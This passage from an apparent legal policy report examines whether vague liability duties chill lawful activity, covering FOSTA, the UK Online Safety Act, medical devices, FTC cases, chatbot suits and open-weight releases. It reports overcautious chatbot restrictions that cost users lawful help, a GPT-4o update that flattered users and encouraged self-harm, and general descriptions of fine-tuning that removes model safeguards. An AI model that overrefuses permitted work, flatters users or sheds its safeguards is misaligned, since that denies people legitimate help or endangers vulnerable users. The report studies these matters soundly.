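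FOSTA did not cause every closure. Federal agents seized Backpage, the best-known site for sex advertisements, five days before the signing, and prosecutors charged its owners under older laws. Congress also meant some sites to close, so closing them was benign deterrence in Schauer's sense, and the chill was the loss of lawful activity on those sites.

In June 2021 Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, reported that federal prosecutors had used the new crime only once, against the operator of a sex-advertising site in 2020. Prosecutors had found it easier to use laws they knew, such as those against racketeering and money laundering. The auditors also said the sex-advertising market had scattered across more platforms, some of them abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence.

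Hacking//Hustling, a group led by sex workers, surveyed about a hundred sex workers online for its 2020 report *Erased*, and 72% said their finances had become less stable since the law passed. These are self-reports from people with good reason to oppose the law, and the survey had no comparison group, but the answers are believable because sex workers directly lost advertising sites.

In July 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington read FOSTA's phrase "promote or facilitate" narrowly, as roughly equivalent to aiding and abetting a crime, and upheld the law against claims that it was vague and restricted too much speech. One challenger was a massage therapist who had lost his main source of customers when Craigslist stopped accepting ads for therapeutic services. The court's reading would have reassured a cautious website owner in 2018, but by 2023 Craigslist's personal ads had been gone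 for five years, and the site did not bring them back.

FOSTA combined an unclear word with the threat of prison, so this record can't show how much each contributed to the chill. It does show that a chill can begin before a law takes effect and persist when prosecutors hardly use it. Craigslist's explanation could also apply to a developer of open models. Craigslist ran the personals for free and couldn't vet every user, and one bad case could have endangered the rest of its business.

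A vague AI duty might frighten people more than FOSTA did, because a developer can breach a duty of reasonable care without intending any harm, while website owners broke this part of FOSTA only if they intended to promote or facilitate prostitution. The publisher of a model's weights also can't see how anyone uses them, whereas Craigslist could read its ads and delete the worst ones. But the AI duties that legislators have proposed mostly carry civil penalties, which are less frightening than prison.

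### The cycling forum and the hamster forum

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to almost any service on which people in the UK can see what other users post. Each service has to assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Services had until 16 March 2025 to complete a written assessment covering 17 kinds of illegal content, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, even if no user had ever posted any. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine any service, even one with no revenue, up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

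In December 2024 the operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, a cycling forum, announced that it would shut down in March, along with about 300 other small forums on the same software. The operator objected to the act's breadth and to the personal liability, and estimated that compliance could cost tens of thousands of pounds, while the cycling forum received a few hundred pounds a month in donations. A forum for hamster owners also closed and directed its members to Instagram. Its organisers said that it had always been safe but that they could not meet the new requirements.

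Ofcom replied that the act required little of small, low-risk services: basic moderation, clear terms, a way for users to complain and a named person responsible for compliance. It published an online tool to guide them through the assessment, and said it did not aim to penalise small services that tried in good faith to comply.

Ofcom would probably behave as it said. But a statement of intent doesn't change the act, and a volunteer who relied on it would bear the consequences if Ofcom changed its mind. She would also have had to find the reassurance among more than a thousand pages of codes and guidance. She could remove all doubt by giving up something that earned her nothing, much as Flipside's owner cleared mirrors and key chains off his shelves.

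There is no reliable count of the forums that closed because of the act. Small forums had been losing members to Facebook, Reddit and Discord for years, and an owner who was already tired of the work might have cited the new law as a reason to stop. A proper study would compare British forums with similar ones that had no users in the UK, and follow them for a while, because a forum may stay open after announcing that it will close. Members of the cycling forum, for example, offered to take it over soon after they heard it was closing.

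The complaints were mainly about the cost of compliance and the size of the maximum fine. The word "proportionate" is open-ended, but even a clear requirement for a 17-part risk assessment would take up a volunteer's evenings. Large platforms can spread the cost of compliance over millions of users, and one of them gained the hamster forum's members.

In AI, the closest equivalent to these forum owners is a hobbyist who adapts a small model and posts it online for free. The revenue thresholds in California's and New York's laws exempt such hobbyists. A law without a revenue threshold would put them in the forum owners' position, and the EU's AI Act might too if their model were part of a high-risk system.

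## Have open-ended duties made products safer?

Legislators accept some lost work in exchange for fewer injuries, so the case for an open-ended duty also depends on whether products became safer under it. The best evidence comes from medical devices, because American regulators record both new devices and reported injuries from them.

### Medical devices after a lawsuit

Patients who sue a device maker usually rely on product liability law, which is about as open-ended as the duties proposed for AI. After someone has been hurt, a jury in many states decides whether the design was defective by weighing its risks against its benefits and comparing it with a safer alternative. Galasso and Luo, who also studied the polymer suppliers, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They counted each company's applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices in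 2,089 narrow categories, and matched these with 37 mass proceedings in which federal courts had grouped 215,483 lawsuits against 16 of the companies.

In device categories that ever faced lawsuits, a company applied to launch something in about 37% of the years without them. While lawsuits were running, that rate fell by about 15 percentage points, or some 40%. A typical proceeding lasted about seven years. Rivals selling the same kind of device also launched less, but their rate fell by only about 6 points. Launches in related categories did not slow, and launches recovered about two years after a case ended.

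A dangerous device could cause both the lawsuits and the slowdown. To rule this out, Galasso and Luo used two quirks of regulation. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public couldn't search, and it received 5.8 million reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones didn't. In 2008, the Supreme Court exempted devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from most suits over their design. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the link between litigation and fewer launches disappeared. Both tests suggest that the lawsuits themselves slowed companies down. The size of the effect is unclear, because the estimates, taken literally, imply that the chance of a launch fell by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

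The sued companies' patenting did not fall, and a larger share of their patents dealt with safety while the lawsuits lasted. But they seem to have held finished products back, partly because a redesign in the middle of a case can look like an admission that the old design was defective, a worry that industry insiders described to Galasso and Luo. Companies lost only about 8% of the proceedings, and the slowdown was much the same whatever the outcome.

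Devices launched during litigation later had fewer reports of problems, and the share of those reports involving death or injury rather than a malfunction was 21 percentage points lower. For devices launched after litigation, the share was 47 points lower. But nobody knows how many patients received each device, and a dangerous device will still have few reports if surgeons avoid it. The share of serious reports is a better guide, since lower sales should reduce every kind of report. However, it would also fall if doctors stopped using a notorious type of device on their sickest patients, even if the devices were no safer.

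All 45 companies were under the same kind of open-ended law, whether or not anyone sued them, so any gain in safety came from enforcement. A precise duty that patients could enforce as easily might have worked as well, but someone would have had to write and update it for 2,089 kinds of device.

### "Reasonable" data security

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has spent two decades working out what an even vaguer law requires. The law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices and doesn't mention computers. Congress never passed a general data security law, so the agency applied the ban to companies with poor defences against hackers, and asked whether their security had been "reasonable". *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), from the Atlantic Council think tank's DFRLab research group, reviews 47 of these cases. Most of the agency's data security cases ended in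 consent decrees, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Federal Trade Commission’s Role in Online Security*, which is critical of the agency. In a consent decree, a company promises specific reforms and faces penalties if it breaks the promise.

Other companies' lawyers read the settlements and the complaints published with them for clues about what the FTC expected. Over time they could put together a list of precautions, such as changing default passwords, encrypting stored card numbers, and fixing flaws that are already public.

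Wyndham, the hotel company, argued that this wasn't fair notice. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. When the FTC sued, Wyndham objected that the agency had never specified which security measures it required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, holding that Wyndham was entitled only to fair warning that the statute might cover its conduct. The statute's test for unfairness weighs harms against benefits, much as Hand did. According to the FTC, Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in its network and stored card numbers in readable text. After two break-ins, Wyndham had good reason to expect that a court might find fault with its security.

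The judges agreed with Wyndham, though, that the consent decrees were of little use to a company trying to work out what the law required. They found the FTC's complaints and its 2007 guide for businesses more helpful.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, did better in court. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In 2018 another federal appeals court threw out the order because it demanded an overhaul without saying what LabMD had to do, so no judge could have decided whether LabMD had obeyed. LabMD had already stopped testing in 2014, which its owner blamed on the FTC's investigation.

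After the two cases, the FTC can still enforce an open-ended duty against past conduct, but its orders for the future must be specific. From 2019 the agency wrote more detailed orders, requiring measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption. It had already published a series in 2017 that drew ten principles from its cases, after businesses complained that they had no clear guidelines, according to JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles.

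By 2019 the FTC had been bringing data security cases for about 17 years. A duty on a few frontier developers would not produce such a steady stream of cases.

It is far less clear whether the FTC's work reduced breaches. According to Vaaler and Greenwood (2024), lawyers generally think that penalties from the FTC and other regulators are too small to make companies spend more on protecting data. Very large breaches continued, including one in 2017 at the credit assessment company Equifax that exposed the financial information of 147 million people. But the number of attackers and the amount of data worth stealing grew over the same years, so breach counts alone can't show whether the FTC's work helped.

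Researchers have studied state laws that require companies to tell customers about a breach more closely than they have studied the FTC's cases. Their estimates conflict, ranging from no effect to preventing as many as half of a company's later breaches. Those laws also impose a fairly clear duty rather than an open-ended one. There seems to be no similar estimate for the FTC's cases, so the evidence that "reasonable security" acquired a more specific meaning is much stronger than the evidence that it made anyone safer.

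### Chatbots under old law

On 22 October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, alleging that the app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. No American statute then specified what a companion chatbot must do when a child talks about suicide. Garcia relied on negligence, product liability and Florida's law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, all of which are older than the technology.

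In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, who declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, let most of the claims go ahead. She also held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expressed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), an article by a technology lawyer, reports that she allowed claims against Google, partly because it had supplied essential computing infrastructure. That puts a cloud provider in a position similar to DuPont's.

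The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they objected that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not use it in conversations about self-harm. In Hand's terms, they were arguing that the burden of the precaution was small because OpenAI had already built it.

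Other families also sued. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion for coordination, which described eight of the cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four of the eight relied partly on negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness. Even plaintiffs who can invoke an open-ended duty will look for a clear rule that the defendant broke, because then they don't have to argue about what was reasonable.

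In another case, OpenAI is contesting how far the duty extends. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A court could accept that argument and still hold a developer responsible for how its chatbot treats a suicidal user.

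No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court dockets published by an app maker. Garcia and the defendants reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, and she dropped the case for good on 15 October. The terms of the settlement aren't on the docket. Three other suits by families against Character Technologies also ended in settlement and dismissal.

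The FTC's settlements were public, so a hotel chain could learn something from what a retailer had agreed to. By contrast, a chatbot developer can learn from Judge Conway's ruling that a missing age check may count as a defect, but not how good an age check has to be.

Suits by state officials may leave a fuller record, because a settlement with a state usually becomes a public court order. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which applies the same long-standing consumer law to a danger unrelated to children's conversations.

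In April 2026 a woman told a California court that ChatGPT was feeding her former boyfriend's delusions about her, and the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). Unlike the LabMD order, this one made clear how to comply.

### Which pressure changed the chatbots?

Both companies altered their products soon after families sued, but other pressures were building at the same time.

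| Date | Lawsuits, laws and publicity | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues on the 22nd | On the same day, Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups, time reminders and tighter limits on content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas parents sue Character.AI on the 9th | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers on the 12th and promises parental controls |
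| August 2025 | Reuters reports on the 14th that Meta's internal rules let chatbots flirt with children; the Raines sue on the 26th | OpenAI outlines better safeguards on the 26th; Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers on the 29th |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven companies on the 11th; parents testify in the Senate on the 16th | OpenAI announces parental controls on the 2nd and launches them on the 29th |
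| October 2025 | California enacts a companion chatbot law on the 13th; senators propose a ban on AI companions for minors on the 28th | Character.AI announces on the 29th that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and before the FTC's demand, so the lawsuit likely prompted them. But lawsuits usually draw press coverage right away, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI feared losing in court or bad publicity. Also, a company that announces new safeguards on the day someone sues it must have started work on them before the suit.

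Meta is a rough comparison. It apparently faced no similar suit from a family over its chatbots in August 2025, but it still restricted them two weeks after the Reuters report. Bad publicity and angry senators can evidently be enough to make a company restrict its chatbots without such a suit.

Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is the hardest to explain. It went far beyond the California law, which required a plan for responding to suicidal users and regular reminders to minors that they were talking to a machine. Calfee and Craswell would expect this from a company facing an unclear duty and severe losses, but a company trying to head off a federal ban would do much the same. In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators rather than lawsuits. That is weak evidence of its motives, since a company in the middle of a case has good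 reason not to present a safety measure as a response to it.

The evidence that open-ended law can act early is stronger than the evidence that it causes companies to change their products. Garcia could sue almost a year before California had a statute on companion chatbots, and Character.AI had already changed its product twice by the time legislators acted.

It is hard to measure how much those changes helped, because chatbots have no equivalent of the FDA's injury database. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from an updated model than from its older GPT-4o. The company chose the test, but the improvement is large. Kentucky's attorney general, however, alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and injure themselves in 2025 conversations. If that is true, the safeguards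 the company announced in late 2024 failed. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added further protections, though one reporter's test can't show how often it still happens.

### What users lost

In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing. A 16-year-old writing a story about a friend's suicide would lose ChatGPT's help, though writing the story is lawful and might be good for her. Altman also wrote that the company would treat users as minors when it was unsure of their age, and that adults might sometimes have to show identification.

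A month later he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said this had made it less useful to many people who had no such problems, and that OpenAI would relax the limits. OpenAI had a commercial reason to say so, but developers rarely admit to having been too careful. The admission also suggests that some excess caution is temporary, at least where a company can adjust its product and earns money from the users who dislike the restrictions.

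Character.AI took the blunter step of ending open-ended chat for all minors, who by the company's account were about a tenth of its users. The ban included those who used it to write stories or practise difficult conversations. Nobody has measured whether these minors are better off. Some may have moved to less careful services, as advertisers did after FOSTA.

Suppliers may restrict lawful uses too. The lawyer writing for Bloomberg Government advises AI companies to consider contracts that forbid clients from modifying the models or using them for high-risk purposes such as mental health, employment or finance. If suppliers followed that advice, a clinic might be unable to buy a model for a carefully supervised counselling tool. The advice doesn't show how many companies have changed their contracts.

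Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is looking for a buyer. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company also had no revenue when investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, and that its founders and dozens of employees left for Google shortly before Garcia sued. Lawsuits probably hastened the collapse of a business that was already weak. The families' settlements were approved the day before the filing, but anyone with an unresolved claim will have to compete with the company's other creditors.

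## Do unclear duties reduce the open release of models?

Unclear duties are a greater burden on developers of open models than on developers of hosted ones, mainly because a developer can't change every user's copy of a model after publishing its weights. Hosted models run on computers the developer controls, so Character.AI and OpenAI could each change their chatbot for every user at once after families sued them.

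### What a developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would keep working. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such fixes work only if the people who built on the model choose to adopt them.

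A company that hosts a model can filter questions and answers and close the accounts of suspected criminals. But anyone running an open model on their own machine can delete the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models this way. They conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make it laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. People determined to do harm may have both.

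Hosted models have a milder version of this problem. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning access that OpenAI gave its customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this result to argue that restricting open weights is misdirected. But a company that sells fine-tuning controls the training process and can check the resulting model before anyone uses it.

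A hosting company can spread its precautions over the life of a model, while an open developer has to take nearly all of them before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one precaution that retraining doesn't easily undo. Casper and colleagues describe a team that filtered out biological weapons topics using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although the filter also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. If a jury had to decide whether a careful developer would have filtered its data, honest experts could testify on both sides. The jury would also have no agreed benchmark, because nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

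A free release also tends to earn its developer little, which is why the developer in the earlier worked example withheld its model.

### Is a stranger's modification foreseeable?

Suppose a developer publishes a model that it has trained to refuse to help with cyberattacks. A stranger retrains the model so that it no longer refuses, and a criminal uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients injured as a result sue the original developer.

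The patients should be able to show easily that the modification was foreseeable, since researchers have published cheap ways of removing safeguards. It is harder to prove that the release caused the harm, because the developer will argue that two other people's deliberate acts broke the chain of causation.

Under the *Restatement*'s test, the outcome depends on why the release was careless. If it was careless because criminals would strip out the safeguards and attack somebody, then such an attack is the risk the developer should have guarded against, and it doesn't break the chain of causation. If the release was careless only because the model revealed private data from its training, the hospital attack is a different kind of harm from the one that made the release careless, like the foot injury from the dropped gun.

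Writers on AI have mostly expected the original developer to avoid liability when someone else fine-tunes its model and causes harm. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) suggested that fine-tuning might break the causal link between the developer and the harm, and doubted that anyone would be liable under current law. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) predicted that if a terrorist used a fine-tuned model to start a pandemic, the person who fine-tuned it would be liable, but considered this unreasonable now that fine-tuning is so easy. That ease also makes fine-tuning more foreseeable, so a court today might be less lenient toward the developer than either paper expected.

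The first prediction also assumed that the original model could not have served the harmful purpose without fine-tuning, an assumption that can fail. If the model could already explain how to attack a hospital network and had only been trained to refuse, the stranger merely removed the refusals, and the dangerous capability came from the developer. If the stranger trained the model on the attack with his own data, the developer contributed much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a clinic that adapts the model to its own records might make it dangerous by accident. A developer that knows this and doesn't warn users would be in a weak legal position.

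The patients must also show that the attack would not have happened without the release. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that in October 2026, before two new American models appeared, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. The developer of a middling model could argue that the criminal would have used one of those instead. Judges may be reluctant to excuse a careless supplier because other suppliers existed, but SB 1047 would have written a similar argument into law with the word "materially". This argument helps the developer of the strongest open model least, because no equal substitute exists. The risk of liability is therefore greatest for the releases that researchers and small companies most want.

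*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract can shift risk between a developer and whoever modifies its model, but such a contract doesn't bind the patients, who never signed it. They could sue the stranger who modified the model, who is more clearly at fault, if they could find him and he had any money. They are likely to pursue the developer because it can pay, as claimants did with DuPont.

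### What developers released

If fear of unclear duties were reducing open release, developers would be publishing fewer or weaker open models, attaching more restrictions, or keeping models out of particular places. There are some examples of each from 2024 to 2026. The figures for how far open models trailed closed ones come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a benchmark score to the release of an open model that matched it.

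| Date | Developer and model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta (US), Llama 3.1 405B | Published, 71 days behind |
| July 2024 | Mistral (France), Large 2 | Published for research and non-commercial use |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek (China), V3 | Published |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Published, 130 days behind |
| August 2025 | OpenAI (US), gpt-oss-120b | Published after a delay |
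| December 2025 | Mistral, Large 3 | Published under a permissive licence |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Kept closed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI (China), Kimi K3 | Published shortly after launch, 95 days behind |
| August 2026 | Meta, Muse Glimmer, a small model | Published |
| October 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Published with commercial limits |
| October 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | Announced, with weights to follow |
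| November 2026 | Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published 12 days after launch, 64 days behind |
| December 2026 | Amazon (US), Ergo | Published, 175 days behind |

Open models have not disappeared. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. These figures probably understate the real gaps, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities, which matter most for misuse, at six to seven months in October.

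The American pattern most needs explaining. Meta published the leading open model in 2024 but kept its new flagship closed in April 2026, while Chinese companies took the lead in open models. Chinese developers supply many of the same American users but face less risk from American lawsuits, because a claimant would struggle to collect from them. Comparing the two groups is less informative than Galasso and Luo's comparison of American and foreign implant makers, because American and Chinese AI developers differ in much more than their exposure to lawsuits.

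Liability also explains the timing poorly. Negligence law applied to American developers throughout, so it can't explain why Meta stopped publishing its best models and then partly resumed. The open-ended state duties could have influenced Meta only before they took effect, and they gave it little reason to change its plans. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, but the model used less than half the computing power that would have brought it under the bill, so its release doesn't show that the bill was harmless. New York's ban on unreasonable risk was in the statute from December 2025 to March 2026, and legislators had agreed to amend the act before Governor Hochul signed it. Muse Spark came out a few weeks after the ban was removed. Meta then returned to open weights in August and October 2026, while senators were discussing a new duty of care.

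### Reasons developers gave

Meta's decision in July 2024 to keep its multimodal Llama models, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, out of the European Union is the best-known case of a developer blaming the law for withholding a model. The company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" without naming a law. Opponents of SB 1047 cited the decision as a warning about AI regulation. In *Meta: Multimodal AI model not coming to the EU*, heise online could not tell whether Meta meant the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act (a competition law) or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, a privacy law).

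Meta decided not to offer future multimodal models in the EU because of concerns about the GDPR, according to Axios' *Scoop: Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024). In May 2024, Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications with a way to opt out. Regulators ordered it to pause the training in June, and privacy authorities sent it dozens of questions a couple of weeks later. Meta still planned to offer a larger text-only Llama model in the EU. When it published its first Llama models that could read images, in September 2024, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU.

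The Meta case is good evidence about unclear law, though not about safety duties. Meta planned to launch in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law. It told Axios that EU regulators were taking much longer than others to interpret existing rules. Since the laws were so similar, the difference was how much guidance the company could get. This is Meta's own account, given while it was pressing those regulators to let it resume training. Meta also had the less drastic option of training without European data, but it said its products needed that data to reflect local language and culture.

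Other developers have also excluded regions. The licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model that the Chinese company Tencent published in December 2024, does not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. All three have strict privacy laws as well as newer laws on AI or online safety, so the exclusion doesn't show which law prompted it.

Delays to open releases mostly had causes other than unclear duties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests and that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. He did not mention liability, but a developer that feared a lawsuit would have behaved the same way. If the tests were worth doing, a duty of care that prompted them would have worked as intended. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot sold access to the model from 23 October 2026 and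 promised the weights by 4 November, which gave the company 12 days of exclusive sales. A staged release also lets a developer watch for unexpected uses before it loses control of the model, though Moonshot's reasons may have been purely commercial.

Meta gave mixed reasons for keeping its strongest models closed in 2026. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because more capable systems raised new safety concerns. When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Meta gave the open model extra safety training because people could download it (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight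 Model to Date*, 2026).

Zuckerberg complained about American law when Meta published Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Scott (2026), in *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model*, quotes him as saying that American laboratories "have to comply with many additional restrictions on training data", which gives foreign ones an advantage. He was asking policymakers for help, so he had good reason to list the worst obstacles. In the remarks Scott quotes, he names restrictions on training data and does not mention liability for misuse or an unclear duty of care.

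### Competition, cost and security

The commercial explanation is stronger than the legal one for most of these choices. A company that has spent heavily on the best model in a field can charge for access, while one that is behind gains more from giving its model away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computers within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and helped Moonshot compete with American rivals that had more computing capacity. Meta's choices fit the same pattern. It kept its stronger model closed and released a weaker one under a licence that lets many but not all developers use it for free.

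This weakens the theory's assumption that developers gain little from a free release. If a release brings a company customers, reputation or the use of other people's computers, the company benefits more than the developer in the worked example did, and a vague duty is less likely to stop the release. The assumption still fits universities and volunteers, who have no paid service to promote.

European law may also have encouraged Meta to open a weaker model while keeping its frontier model closed. The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) argues that this rewards Meta's strategy. But a model whose licence limits commercial use may not qualify for the exemption, so Meta probably wasn't relying on it. The US government made open release slightly easier. *White House AI vetting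 plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the administration's voluntary review of advanced models would leave out open ones.

Concern about misuse also discourages open release, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the law. As open models approach the frontier in hacking or biology, responsible developers will hesitate more to release them, whatever the law requires. The same danger raises expected damages, so the same test result may lead one developer to withhold a model for safety and another to withhold it for fear of liability.

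If a new duty did deter American developers from releasing open models, much of the effect might be that people use other developers' models instead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. The US government considered banning Chinese open models and decided against it, although *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes restrictions on government purchases. As long as American open models trail Chinese ones, withholding them would prevent little misuse, and most users would lose little, apart from those, such as some government contractors, who can't use a Chinese model. If an American developer took the lead, withholding its models would prevent more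 misuse, but users would also lose more.

### Universities, volunteers and model hubs

The theory predicts that unclear duties most affect people who give models away without the backing of a business. These people are also the hardest to observe, because most of them publish on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, where a cancelled upload leaves no record.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use, and only 21% had an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses. The low share with a policy is probably only weak evidence that developers don't fear being blamed for misuse, because such a policy gives them limited protection. A permissive licence can override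 it, American courts are sceptical of terms that users never clearly accepted, and the developer usually can't detect violations. Writing down a forbidden use may even help a claimant show that the developer foresaw it, as with the CV tool whose maker banned its use for dismissals.

Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models have usage policies, while the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which made up 19% of the list, mostly have permissive licences and a usage policy that their documentation doesn't mention. This fits the idea that companies with more to lose in American courts are more careful about restricting use, but DeepSeek, which is also Chinese, restricts the use of some of its models too.

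Chae and colleagues counted models on a single date, so their figures can't show whether uploads rose or fell after any law. The top 500 also leaves out nearly every student and hobbyist. A study that could detect a chilling effect would follow small publishers over time. It might compare uploads from EU countries with uploads from elsewhere before and after August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The researcher would have to work out where each account was based, separate original models from trivial copies, and allow for the rapid growth of uploads everywhere. Such a study could test Howard's prediction about researchers censoring themselves and Wernick and Meding's about cautious university lawyers.

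Some public institutions have kept releasing models openly. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. But Switzerland is outside the EU, and one release doesn't show how many others legal departments blocked.

Mozilla's survey offers indirect evidence from people who use open models in their work and might be liable for what they build. Among about 1,400 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge. The share was 20% in Western Europe and Israel and 27% in North America, the reverse of what one would expect if the AI Act were deterring developers. Those who had stopped using open models complained of compliance no more often than those who still used them, and mostly blamed the work of running the models. The survey combined legal compliance with security, though, so a European worried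 about the law and an American worried about hackers would have given the same answer.

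## Do unclear duties change what developers test, record and publish about safety?

Anyone can see that a developer has published a model's weights, but almost nobody outside the company sees the safety work behind that decision. A developer worried about an unclear duty might test more, so that it can show a jury how careful it was. Or it might test less, write less down or send the results only to its lawyers, because a jury could also read any results it recorded.

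### A test result helps both sides

Suppose an engineer gives a new model a set of hacking tasks, and it writes working code that would shut down a common type of hospital server. She emails her manager about the result. The company adds a filter that it expects to catch such requests, and releases the model. A year later a criminal gets past the filter and uses the model to attack a hospital, and injured patients sue.

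Before an American civil trial, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. The patients' lawyers will ask for the test results and the email. The company can use them to show that it looked for dangers and acted on what it found, but the patients can use them to show that it knew about this danger and chose a filter when it could have delayed the release. Proof that the company knew can also increase what it has to pay if it loses, because many states allow punitive damages, extra money meant to punish, against a defendant that consciously ignored a serious risk.

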